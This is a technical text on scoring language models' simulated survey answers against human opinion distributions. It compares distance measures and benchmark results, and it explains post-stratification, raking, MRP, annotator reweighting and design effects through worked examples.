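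We turn the public's distribution into the uniform model's by moving 0.20 of the population inwards from each end of the scale, half of it by one step and half by two. The total is 0.6 steps, or 0.15 after dividing by 4. Turning the public's distribution into the lopsided model's changes slightly fewer answers, but 0.25 of the population has to move the whole length of the scale, from 5 to 1. With the smaller moves from options 2 and 4, the total is 1.2 steps, or 0.30.

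The Wasserstein distance, measured in steps, is always at least the gap between the two means. The lopsided model has a mean of 1.8 and the public has a mean of 3, so the gap in means accounts for the entire Wasserstein distance of 1.2 steps. Wasserstein distance therefore suits someone who mainly cares which way opinion leans, while total variation is better for someone who cares whether the model gives each answer as often as people do.

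Neither measures polarization. The uniform model fills the empty middle of the scale, yet it scores well on Wasserstein distance because it moves answers only a short way. A developer who wants to preserve the two camps should also report the variance or agreement A.

The choice of distance also affects which constant answer looks best. Total variation is lowest for a model that always gives the most popular answer, while Wasserstein distance is lowest for one that always gives the median. In the running example, a model that always answers 1 does better than one that always answers 3 on total variation (0.60 against 1) but worse on Wasserstein distance (0.50 against 0.45).

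Averaging two measures can still hide differences between models' mistakes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance with equal weight. The uniform and lopsided models would score 0.28 and 0.30 on that composite, although their mistakes are very different.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

These two datasets came with different measures. For OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* used 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance, averaged over questions. The researchers wanted a measure that accounts for the order of the answer options, which total variation ignores. If everyone answered "a great deal", total variation would score a model that always answers "a fair amount" the same as one that always answers "not at all".

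"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and 60 groups within it. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. For most models, the gap was comparable to the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were often further from the public than base models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most common answers would have made it appear to represent Democrats very well.

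*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, again averaged over questions, on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. *CultureBank* (2024), which repeats their evaluation, gives the formula with the square root. This score ignores the order of the answer options, so a model that answers "agree" where a country answers "agree strongly" loses as much as one that answers "disagree strongly".

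The one model tested, an Anthropic assistant, gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's, but translating the questions didn't reliably move them towards those of the language's speakers. The model also put far too much probability on single answers. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. When told to answer as a Russian, it gave a probability of 73.9% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians held.

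These results describe models that are long out of date. The scoring rules have lasted better, and so has the difficulty of interpreting them.

### What counts as a good score

An OpinionQA score of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds, because a uniform guess scores 0.85 on the running example. A uniform guess also does nearly as well on real questions. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), it was on average 0.582 steps from the human answers to 59 four-option economic questions from a Pew poll, which is a score of about 0.81 on OpinionQA's scale. In 2023, the base model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.83 across ideological and income groups, and text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but ada may have scored higher more because it spread its answers evenly across the options than because it knew anything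 about public opinion.

SimBench builds the uniform guess into its score. For one question, Hu and colleagues define it as

S = 100 × (1 − TV(p, q) / TV(p, u)),

where u is the uniform distribution. The lopsided model would score 12.5 on the running example, and the model that always answers 3 would score −150. If we put Wasserstein distance into the same formula, the lopsided model drops to −100, so even the verdict that it beats a uniform guess depends on the measure. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average uniform distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when human answers are themselves uniform. Of the 45 models they tested in 2025, ten scored below zero.

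The two measures also give different results on real data. Grief-Albert and colleagues had three base models answer interview questions as members of the public and as members of six groups, which gave 21 comparisons. The base models beat a uniform guess in 20 of them on Wasserstein distance but only 11 on total variation. Their answers tended to be near the right options but not in the right proportions. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to state the percentages, and it did well on both measures, closing 48% of the gap between a uniform guess and a perfect match on total variation and 54% on Wasserstein distance.

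A uniform guess is easy to beat. Real human answers often provide a harder baseline, as the pooled answers did in the noodle experiment. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) shuffled the real answers among respondents, which keeps the pooled distribution but removes any difference between groups. A model that can't beat this baseline on subgroups is no more informative about them than the pooled distribution. To estimate the best score a model could achieve, they repeatedly compared a third of the human sample with the full data.

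Even two samples of the same population differ by chance, so it is important to measure the distance between groups of people too. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) split human respondents in half and found a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 between the halves on a scale measuring belief in a just world. Across many ways of setting up the models, the average distance from the human data was 0.19. On a second scale, about gut feelings towards racial groups, the figures were 0.03 and 0.07. Some setups were about as close to the human data as the human halves were to each other, so a researcher who tried enough setups could report a very good match.

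People are sometimes far apart too. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared labels for speeches, which are not opinions but pose the same measurement problem. On detailed labels, the models looked almost as good as people. Their combined labels had a total variation distance of 0.49 from the human ones, compared with 0.45 between human annotators and 0.75 for random labels. With broader categories, the models looked clearly worse than people, because their distance fell only to 0.32 while the distance between humans fell to 0.19.

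A statistical test can show that two distributions differ, but not how large the difference is or what kind of error caused it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested whether simulated and real answers to 22 questions could have come from the same distribution, and rejected this for 20 of them with a model that had no special training. The summary statistics are more useful here. The model's means ranked the questions fairly well (a correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking), but its variances did not (0.31). The model's variances averaged 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people.

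### Distance measured in respondents

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, converts distance into a number of people. It starts from the squared error, Σ (pₖ − qₖ)², where pₖ is the share of the public choosing answer k and qₖ is the share the model predicts. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where V = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ). If G is the model's average squared error over many questions and V̄ is the average of V over the same questions, the model is worth r = V̄/G respondents, meaning that its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a poll of r randomly chosen people.

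The definition applies to a set of questions, but the running example, where V is 0.66, shows how it behaves. The uniform model has a squared error of 0.14 and is worth 4.7 respondents, while the lopsided model has a squared error of 0.19 and is worth 3.5. Like total variation, squared error ignores the order of the options, but it reverses total variation's ranking of these two models because squaring gives extra weight to large errors on single options, and the lopsided model is off by 0.35 on option 1.

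Bang and colleagues tested 16 models on 961 older questions, including items from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and on 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training. Some of their results, in respondents:

| Source of the prediction | Older questions | New polls |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Average human answer to other questions with the same options | 8.1 | 13.4 |
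| Another population's answer to the same question | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 |

The best models now clearly beat all three baselines, although for the new polls the two human baselines were available for only 101 and 24 questions. None of the five open models in the study beat the answer from another population on the older questions. A poll of only 23 respondents would typically be off by about 8 percentage points on each option for a question as divided as the running example.

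Results also depend heavily on the survey. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on the OpinionQA questions but 13 on GlobalOpinionQA's. It reached 345 on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, but Bang and colleagues suspect that this score reflects memorized results. The new polls reduce that worry, and the models ranked in almost the same order on them. The order also stayed almost the same when the researchers replaced squared error with Kullback-Leibler divergence. The choice of measure matters less when one model is consistently better than when two models make different kinds of mistakes.

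### High agreement and poor agreement from the same answers

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models to reproduce a survey of 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. Each model simulated the whole group ten times. Agreement with the human answers looked high when they measured it as 1 − JSD. They also calculated a chi-square divergence,

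χ² = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)² / pₖ,

and converted it to a score of 1/(1 + χ²). By that score, most of the models matched poorly.

The chi-square formula divides by pₖ, the share of people who chose answer k, so a small error on a rare answer greatly increases the divergence. Suppose people answer (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and a model predicts (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). The model scores 0.97 by 1 − JSD but 0.55 by the chi-square formula. Almost all of the chi-square divergence, 0.81 out of 0.82, comes from the third option, which only 1% of people chose. Giarimpampa and colleagues concluded that the models captured the general shape of the answers but gave too much probability to rare options.

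Calling the first score relative similarity and the second absolute fit seems misleading, since both compare the same models with the same human answers and differ only in how they weight the errors. A chi-square score makes sense if rare answers matter, for example if the survey is meant to find an unusual practice. But with 20 respondents, one person is 5% of the sample, so the score depends most on the options for which the survey provides the least information.

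*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. On OpinionQA's scale, GPT-4o mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on those that did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. The drop supports the paper's conclusion that models represent religious opinion less well. But a uniform guess can also score above 80% on this scale, so the percentages alone don't show that the models represent opinion well on other subjects.

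The paper also lists a score of 0.95 for a small Llama model in Taiwan next to a Jensen-Shannon figure of 0.88 in English and 0.81 in Chinese. These can't describe the same questions, because even if 0.81 is the square-root version, it requires answers to move by at least 0.66 steps on average, while a score of 0.95 on a five-option question allows only 0.2. The text links the high scores to non-religious questions and the large divergences to religious ones. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, asking in Sinhala instead of English helped a lot by the Jensen-Shannon figure, which fell from 0.47 to 0.32, but hardly at all by Hellinger distance, another bounded measure that ignores the order of the answer options, which fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

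### "Don't know" and other answers off the scale

Before calculating any distance, a researcher has to decide what to do with people who didn't pick a point on the scale. OpinionQA leaves out refusals, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, and compares refusal rates separately. It places a final hedging option, such as "neither", at the average position of the others. GlobalOpinionQA keeps "don't know" as an ordinary option, which is easy with a measure that ignores the order of the options.

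Suppose 20% of the population in the running example answer "don't know", and the rest divide as before. A model's answers have the same distribution as the rest but never include "don't know". The distance is 0 if the researcher drops the "don't know" answers, but total variation is 0.20 if they are kept. Normalized Wasserstein is then 0.09 if the researcher codes "don't know" as the middle of the scale, and 0.12 if the researcher carelessly codes it as a sixth point after "strongly agree".

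Dropping "don't know" answers and refusals changes the target population to people who have an opinion and are willing to give it. Placing them in the middle of the scale treats uncertainty as moderation, which is a poor assumption in a polarized population. This matters in practice because models under-predict these answers. Bang and colleagues found this in the token probabilities of three small open models, which were also overconfident. Without a correction for both problems, the three models were equivalent to 1.8, 3.9 and 1.3 respondents, all below the 4.4 for a uniform guess.

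For a simulator, the safest approach is to report the share of "don't know" answers alongside the distance calculated from the remaining answers. An assistant declining to take a side is different from a respondent having no view, so the assistant's refusals shouldn't count as matches for "don't know" answers.

### Averaging over questions

Nearly every published score is an average over questions. The distance has to be measured for each question before averaging, because averaging the answer shares first would let an error towards "agree" on one question cancel an error towards "disagree" on another.

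Even a correct average can hide where the errors are. Suppose one model is perfect on nine of ten yes/no questions and wrong by 50 percentage points on the tenth, while another is wrong by 5 points on all ten. Both have an average total variation of 0.05, but the first model's average squared error is ten times as large. The difference may not matter to someone who needs a rough picture of public opinion, but it will matter to someone who is about to act on the tenth question.

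Real errors are closer to the first pattern. The worst tenth of the older questions accounted for 51% of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error. On three-quarters of the questions, the model did at least about as well as its average, which is equivalent to a sample of 23 respondents. On a quarter, it did as well as a sample of 179 or more. A user can't tell from the average whether the model will do well or badly on their question.

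The mix of questions also affects the result. SimBench takes at most 500 questions from each dataset, so a dataset with fewer carries less weight in the overall score. Of the 961 older questions Bang and colleagues used, only 21 came from the General Social Survey, where Claude Fable 5.2 did best, while 140 came from GlobalOpinionQA, where it did worst. A different mix would have given the model a different worth for the same answers.

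## Post-stratification and the choice of population

The distances in the previous section all compare a model with a given human distribution. But the people who answer online surveys, or who rate a model's replies for pay, are rarely a representative sample of the public. A model that matches them perfectly may still be a poor match for the population the developer had in mind.

Survey researchers correct unbalanced samples by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to answers from overrepresented ones. Reweighting human answers can correct the target that a model is aligned to. Reweighting synthetic respondents helps much less, because their main errors usually don't come from an unbalanced mix of groups.

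### Post-stratification

Suppose 1,000 paid raters say whether they agree with a policy. Eight hundred of them are under 40, but only 45% of the population is. The two age groups are the cells, and post-stratification gives everyone in cell j the same weight,

wⱼ = Pⱼ / Sⱼ,

where Pⱼ is the cell's share of the population and Sⱼ is its share of the sample.

| | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
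|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.5625 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 40 and over | 0.20 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total, unweighted | | | | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Total, weighted | | | | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Of the 800 younger raters, 560 agree, and each counts as 0.5625 of a person. Of the 200 older raters, 60 agree, and each counts as 2.75 people. The weighted number who agree is 560 × 0.5625 + 60 × 2.75 = 480, down from 620 before weighting. The same calculation raises the number who disagree from 180 to 320. The neutral share stays at 0.20 because it is the same in both age groups.

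If pₖⱼ is the share of cell j that chose option k, the weighted share for that option is

qₖ = Σ Pⱼ pₖⱼ, summing over the cells.

This formula gives a share for every option, so post-stratification produces a whole distribution, not just a mean. Each weight applies to a person's full set of answers, so the same weights also correct the variance and the correlations between questions. A developer who keeps only the weighted mean loses most of this information. If agree counts as 1, neutral as 0 and disagree as −1, reweighting moves the mean from 0.44 to 0.16 and raises the variance from 0.61 to 0.77. Both changes happen because the two camps are closer in size, and no more people are neutral than before. A developer who saw only the mean could mistake this for a move towards neutrality.

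A model that matched the raters' distribution of answers perfectly would have a total variation distance of 0.14 from the population's distribution. "Agree" is the most popular answer in both groups, so a test that checks only the most popular answer would miss this difference.

### Raking

Post-stratification on several characteristics requires the population share of every combination of them. Official statistics may give the share of people over 40 and the share with a degree, but not the share who are over 40 and have a degree. Raking requires only the separate shares. It adjusts the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and repeats this until all of them match at once.

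Suppose 35% of the population has a degree, compared with 65% of the raters:

| Cell | Raters | After matching age | After matching education | Final | True population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.142 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| Under 40, no degree | 0.300 | 0.169 | 0.358 | 0.325 | 0.250 |
| 40 and over, degree | 0.150 | 0.413 | 0.208 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| 40 and over, no degree | 0.050 | 0.138 | 0.292 | 0.325 | 0.400 |

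Matching education pushes the share of people under 40 back up from 0.45 to 0.50, so the procedure has to adjust age again. After a few rounds both totals are right, but the cells, which combine age and education, are still wrong. Among the raters, older people are more likely than younger people to have a degree, while in the population younger people are more likely to have one. Raking keeps the raters' association between age and education because the separate totals don't determine how the two are related.

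Whether this matters depends on the survey question. If having a degree changes agreement by the same amount in both age groups, the errors in the cells cancel and the total is correct. But if a degree raises agreement by 20 points among younger people and lowers it by 20 points among older people, the raked total is 3 points too low.

Raking can also fail outright in small samples. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compares estimators on a Korean media survey. In 13.5% of its samples of 50 people, no set of weights could match the totals for sex, age and education. With samples of 100, this happened about 1% of the time.

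### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Small cells are a problem for post-stratification too. If a cell contains four raters, their answers stand in for everyone like them, and a cell with no raters has no answers to reweight. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) first uses a regression to estimate the answers in every cell, using information from similar cells. It then combines the estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

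Kim's regression for a yes/no question is

logit(pⱼ) = α + β × sexⱼ + u(ageⱼ),

where pⱼ is the share of cell j who say yes and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Each age group has its own effect u, and the model assumes that these effects come from a common bell curve whose width it estimates from the data. If the age groups look alike, the curve is narrow and pulls their estimates together. If they differ clearly, the curve is wide and leaves them mostly alone.

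A simpler estimator in the same study shows the effect of this pooling. If y of the n people in a cell say yes, the estimated share is (y + κμ)/(n + κ), where μ is the average over all cells and κ sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward μ. Suppose three of the four people in a cell say yes, μ is 0.30 and κ is 12. The estimate is 0.41 instead of 0.75. If 300 out of 400 people had said yes, it would be 0.74, because the average has little effect on a large cell. Ordinary weighting doesn't pool. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (Yao and Tikhonov, 2026) adapts MRP to a general problem in statistical computing and shows that ordinary weighting is also the special case with no smoothing there.

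MRP gives a distribution of answers only if its regression models one. For the raters' three-option question, the regression needs to estimate the share of people in each cell who would choose each option. A regression fitted to the average answer will produce only an average, however carefully the researcher weights the cells.

Kim preregistered ten estimators and tested them on the same random samples of 50 to 800 people, estimating how many people in each of 14 groups, defined by sex and age, used services such as YouTube and messaging apps. The average error of the multilevel model fell from 8.76 percentage points with 50 people to 3.02 with 800. Direct estimation, which uses only the answers from the group in question, would need about 384 people to be as accurate as the multilevel model was with 100. Raking stayed within 0.05 points of direct estimation throughout.

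These results cover only the regression half of MRP. Kim scored the groups separately and did not combine them into a national total, where the gain would probably be smaller because errors in different groups partly cancel. The questions were also about behaviour, not opinion. The model understated the uncertainty in its estimates, as its 95% intervals contained the right value only 86% of the time with 50 people and 82% with 800.

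An old survey can be more useful than a small new one. The previous year's full results, from 9,699 people, had an error of 3.67 points without any adjustment, lower than the error of every other estimator with 50 or 100 new respondents.

### When people who answer differ from people who don't

All three methods assume that, within each cell, the people who answer resemble the people who don't. If a share r of a cell would take part in a survey, and the share who agree is a₁ among those people and a₀ among the rest, the estimate for the cell is off by (1 − r)(a₁ − a₀).

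Suppose half of the people over 40 would never join a rating platform, and 10% of them agree with the policy, compared with 30% of the older people who do join. The estimate for the older cell is then 10 points too high, and the national estimate is 0.48 when the true figure is 0.425. Recruiting more raters from the same platform would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

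Reweighting can make the estimate less accurate. If 70% of people agree both above and below age 40, but only an unusual minority of the older group become raters, the unweighted estimate is 62% and the weighted estimate is 48%, because the weights multiply the influence of the least typical people in the sample.

The weights also depend on raters describing themselves truthfully. If 4% of all raters (40 of the 800 younger ones) falsely claim to be over 40, the weighted share who agree rises from 0.48 to 0.52. Dishonest respondents are hard to screen out. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods for the Pew Research Center. One of them, matching respondents to voter files, increased error because it removed genuine respondents.

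The assumption is more plausible when the weighting characteristics are better chosen. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics correlate with the answers. Age and sex are the easiest to obtain, but a sample can match the census on both and still be more educated, or more used to AI, than the public. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. However, adding characteristics makes the cells smaller, and very unequal weights make estimates less precise.

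### Reweighting the people who train and judge models

Developers can apply the same weights to the human judgments they train on. Eckman and colleagues do this by duplicating labels. In their simulation, half the population readily calls a tweet offensive and half is reluctant to, but each tweet has six labels from the reluctant half and only three from the other. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for the reluctant half and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for the other. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researchers use each label from the underrepresented half twice. In the earlier example, using five copies of each older rater's answers would lower the share of younger people to 44%, close to the 45% in the population.

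A classifier trained on the adjusted labels estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. Without the adjustment, the error grew as the two groups' judgments moved further apart. Standard accuracy showed little difference because it measures only whether the yes/no label is right. It would also miss the change in the raters' example, where "agree" remains the most common answer after reweighting. The adjustment had no clear benefit for hate speech, which was rarer in the data.

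The simulation was a favourable test because annotators differed only because of their group membership, so the assumption about people who don't answer held by design. Real annotators also differ in ways that nobody has recorded.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous models at once and say which was better. They collected roughly equal numbers of comparisons from each of 22 groups based on country, age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to census figures. This gave small groups enough data for separate estimates without letting them dominate the overall ranking.

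Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. An evaluation that relied on young volunteers would have overrated Mistral's Magistral Medium, which came first out of 28 models among Americans aged 18 to 34, but fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age.

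Petrova and colleagues' method, which they call post-stratification, works more like raking. It adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, each averaged with its own population weights, so it can't capture a preference found only among, say, older Republicans. The political weights have to come from a source other than the census, since neither country's census asks about party. The method produces one score per model, not a distribution of opinion.

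### Whose opinion is the target?

Reweighting requires a developer to say who the population is, and no formula can settle that. In the raters' example, if a is the share of the population under 40, the share who agree is 0.30 + 0.40a and the share who disagree is 0.50 − 0.40a. The table uses invented figures for a chatbot's users:

| Target population | Under 40 | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
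| Users, counted once per conversation | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The raters | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Users, counted once each | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| The country | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The share who disagree doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although the human answers are the same throughout. Even "our users" is ambiguous, because counting conversations gives heavy users more influence than counting people does.

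For a simulator, the research question usually determines which population to match. An election forecast needs likely voters, and a test of a new product needs potential customers. For an assistant, the choice is as much political as technical. The case for matching users is that they read the answers. But a widely used assistant also affects people who never use it, and a target based on users can drift. If people who dislike the assistant's views leave, the remaining users agree with it more, and the next version will match them even more closely.

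If the target is all of humanity, the developer also has to decide how much weight each country gets. If each person counts equally, India and China make up about 35% of the total. If each country counts equally, one Zimbabwean has more influence than 80 Indians. In either case the developer needs answers from people in all these countries, because reweighting American raters to match the world's age distribution would assume that a 25-year-old in Lagos thinks like a 25-year-old in Chicago.

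Even for a single country, researchers must choose which population to match. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions* compared a million synthetic Korean personas, released by Nvidia in April 2026, with several official Korean counts of people aged 19 and over. The resident register had 44.0 million people that month, including citizens living abroad but no foreigners. The 2024 census counted 42.6 million citizens living in the country, or 44.6 million people including foreign residents.

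Across 204 cells of sex, age and province, the total variation distance from the personas was 1.81 percentage points for the register and 0.56 points for the census count of citizens. The same dataset looks three times as accurate when the population is defined differently and counted at a different date. The date matters because the register's distribution shifted between January 2025 and April 2026 by more than twice the smallest distance between it and the personas.

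### Reweighting synthetic respondents

The Korean study also tried both ways of correcting the personas. Post-stratification was possible because none of the 204 cells was empty. That is easy to achieve with a million personas but not with 1,000 raters, who would average fewer than five per cell. Raking reduced the variation in distance between reference months to about a fifth of its original size. Neither method needed extreme weights. The mix of personas is therefore fairly easy to correct, but this is no evidence of how a model will answer on their behalf.

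Suppose a model answers option k in a share mₖⱼ of cases when it plays people in cell j, while real people in that cell choose it in a share pₖⱼ. If Sⱼ is the cell's share of the personas, the error in the total for that option is

Σ (Sⱼ − Pⱼ) mₖⱼ + Σ Pⱼ (mₖⱼ − pₖⱼ).

The first sum is the error from having the wrong mix of personas, and post-stratification removes it. It cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two mixes, so for the Korean personas and the April 2026 register it is at most 1.81 points. The second sum is the error in how the model answers for each cell, and correct weights do not change it.

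Suppose a model matches the answers of people under 40 exactly but gives a stereotyped distribution of (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) for everyone older. Even with the right mix of ages, its overall distribution is (0.37, 0.145, 0.485). "Disagree" becomes the most common answer, although only 32% of the population chose it. With human raters, there is some reason to hope that the second sum is small, because the answers come from members of the cell.

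Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, raked panels of up to 500 simulated Americans, Britons and Germans and compared their answers to six sets of questions with real people's answers from four surveys. When the simulated people ticked every answer that applied to them, raking increased the average error from 17.56 to 17.71 points. When they gave a probability for each answer, it reduced the error from 10.64 to 10.60. The panels' age, sex, region and education shares were off by at most 5.4 points before raking, so there was little to correct, and raking might have helped a badly unbalanced panel more.

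In another of Doudkin's results, two of the five models tested on a question about recent life events produced no simulated Americans who reported visiting an emergency room, although 22.1% of real Americans did. Reweighting cannot correct this error, because if the share is zero in every cell, every weighted average of the cells is also zero. Doudkin works for a company with a commercial interest in synthetic panels, but these results count against the usual way of validating them.

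Gordon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Do richer personas improve LLM survey simulation? A fidelity paradox* (2026). They surveyed 996 Americans and simulated them with language models. According to Kim, applying the same MRP procedure to the simulated answers as to the human ones did not change the remaining error. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that asking each simulated person for probabilities instead of a single answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. The formula would predict both results if most of the error lay within cells. Gordon works for Prolific, which recruits human participants for research, so the company has an interest in the finding.

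### Synthetic answers alongside real ones

Synthetic answers may still help a small human survey. Kim's tournament included panels of synthetic respondents generated with Gemini and EXAONE, a Korean model. Some tests left one group out of the human sample, as if the survey had failed to reach it, and used each method to estimate that group's answers.

Using the synthetic answers as a starting point and updating them with human data failed. When the synthetic share replaces μ in the formula (y + κμ)/(n + κ), the estimate for a group with no respondents is exactly the synthetic share. People in other groups couldn't change that estimate, so with EXAONE's panel the error stayed almost the same, at 14.42 points with 50 people in the sample and 14.43 with 800. Guessing the overall average did better, with an error of 12.09 points at 800 people.

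Correcting the synthetic panel for its average bias in the other groups worked better. With 50 respondents, the error fell to 9.52 points, compared with 11.09 for the multilevel model. But this advantage wasn't consistent across samples and had disappeared by 100 respondents. With 800, the multilevel model's error was 4.59 points. A version of that model with more detailed age effects had an error of 9.86 points with 50 respondents, which leaves the synthetic panel little advantage.

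The synthetic answers were most useful as a covariate, an extra predictor in the regression. The model uses the human data to estimate how much weight to give the pattern of differences between synthetic groups, without having to rely on their overall level. With Gemini's panel, this cut the multilevel model's error for missing groups by 2.75 points with 50 people and by 0.93 with 800. With EXAONE's panel, the reduction was always below one point. Kim added this method after the preregistered tests, so it needs replication.

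The tournament's personas also included nobody under 19, which no method of weighting could correct. The synthetic "teenagers" were therefore all 19, while those in the survey were 10 to 19. The synthetic answers were 7.45 points from those of real 19-year-olds but 11.84 points from those of the whole age group. Developers can check for missing groups before generating any answers.

Researchers can also use a language model to gather data on real people instead of simulating respondents. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) used one to infer people's characteristics and voting behaviour from their social media accounts before the 2020 American election, then used MRP to estimate each state's vote. Because the opinions came from real people, reweighting could correct for differences between the sample and the electorate, although the model's mistakes in reading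 the accounts would carry over into the estimates.

### Recruiting a balanced sample

Instead of correcting an unbalanced sample, developers can recruit a better one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that developers who collect preference data define the target population, set quotas for each group, and recruit through several channels to reach people whom a single platform would miss. If developers also record annotators' characteristics, they can use post-stratification to correct any remaining imbalance. Quotas still rely on the assumption that people who take part resemble those who don't, but they avoid the loss of precision that large weights cause.

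Datasets advertised as diverse vary a good deal in whom they include. PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with models and their ratings of the replies, has participants from 75 countries. But *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 40% of them are American or British, more than 65% are white, and the highly educated are overrepresented. Americans and Britons are about 5% of the world's people, so a developer who wanted to represent humanity would have to give each American or British participant a weight of about one eighth. Weighting still wouldn't supply any opinions from countries with no participants.

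Community Alignment, a larger dataset built to capture differences between communities, has about 3,500 annotators in five countries, three of them non-Western, so it is a more plausible source for those countries than for the world.

PLURAL uses existing surveys instead of recruiting new raters. Agarwal and colleagues used the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries and 156,658 respondents. From each of 20 countries, they drew 100 people in proportion to the population's mix of sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which gives 24 cells per country with an average of about four people in each. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected reply, about 500,000 in all.

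The sampling deals better with the problem of who takes part than a rating platform can, but converting the survey answers into generated replies puts a model back between the person and the data. A simple classifier choosing among five countries could identify a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated replies, so some of the difference between countries was lost, or at least became harder to detect. Within countries, individuals differed from one another about as much as they had in the original answers.

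Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five countries, so they didn't have to decide how much weight to give each country in a combined model. This reduced the error on a test of cultural values by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. But the test compared each model's average score with a national average, so it didn't measure whether the model reproduced the disagreement within a country. The national averages also came from a survey of middle managers, so a model trained to match a country's whole population had to match its middle managers to get a perfect score.

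## Design effects and the precision of an opinion target

Reweighting can make an estimate of public opinion better reflect the right population, but it usually makes the estimate noisier, because some people's answers count for much more than others'. The design effect measures this loss of precision as the variance of a survey estimate divided by the variance a simple random sample of the same size would give. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect, so a survey of 1,000 people with a design effect of 2 is as precise as a simple random sample of 500. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965, with one formula for unequal weights and another for respondents sampled in clusters.

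### The cost of unequal weights

If person i gives the answer yᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, the weighted mean is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. When the answers are independent and all have the same variance σ², the weighted mean has a variance of σ²Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². The mean of a simple random sample of n people has a variance of σ²/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = nΣwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)² = 1 + CV²,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

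In the previous section's example, 800 younger raters each had a weight of 0.5625 and 200 older raters each had a weight of 2.75. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,766, so the design effect is 1.77 and the 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 566 equally weighted raters. On a question that splits the public evenly, the 95% margin of error rises from 3.1 to 4.1 percentage points.

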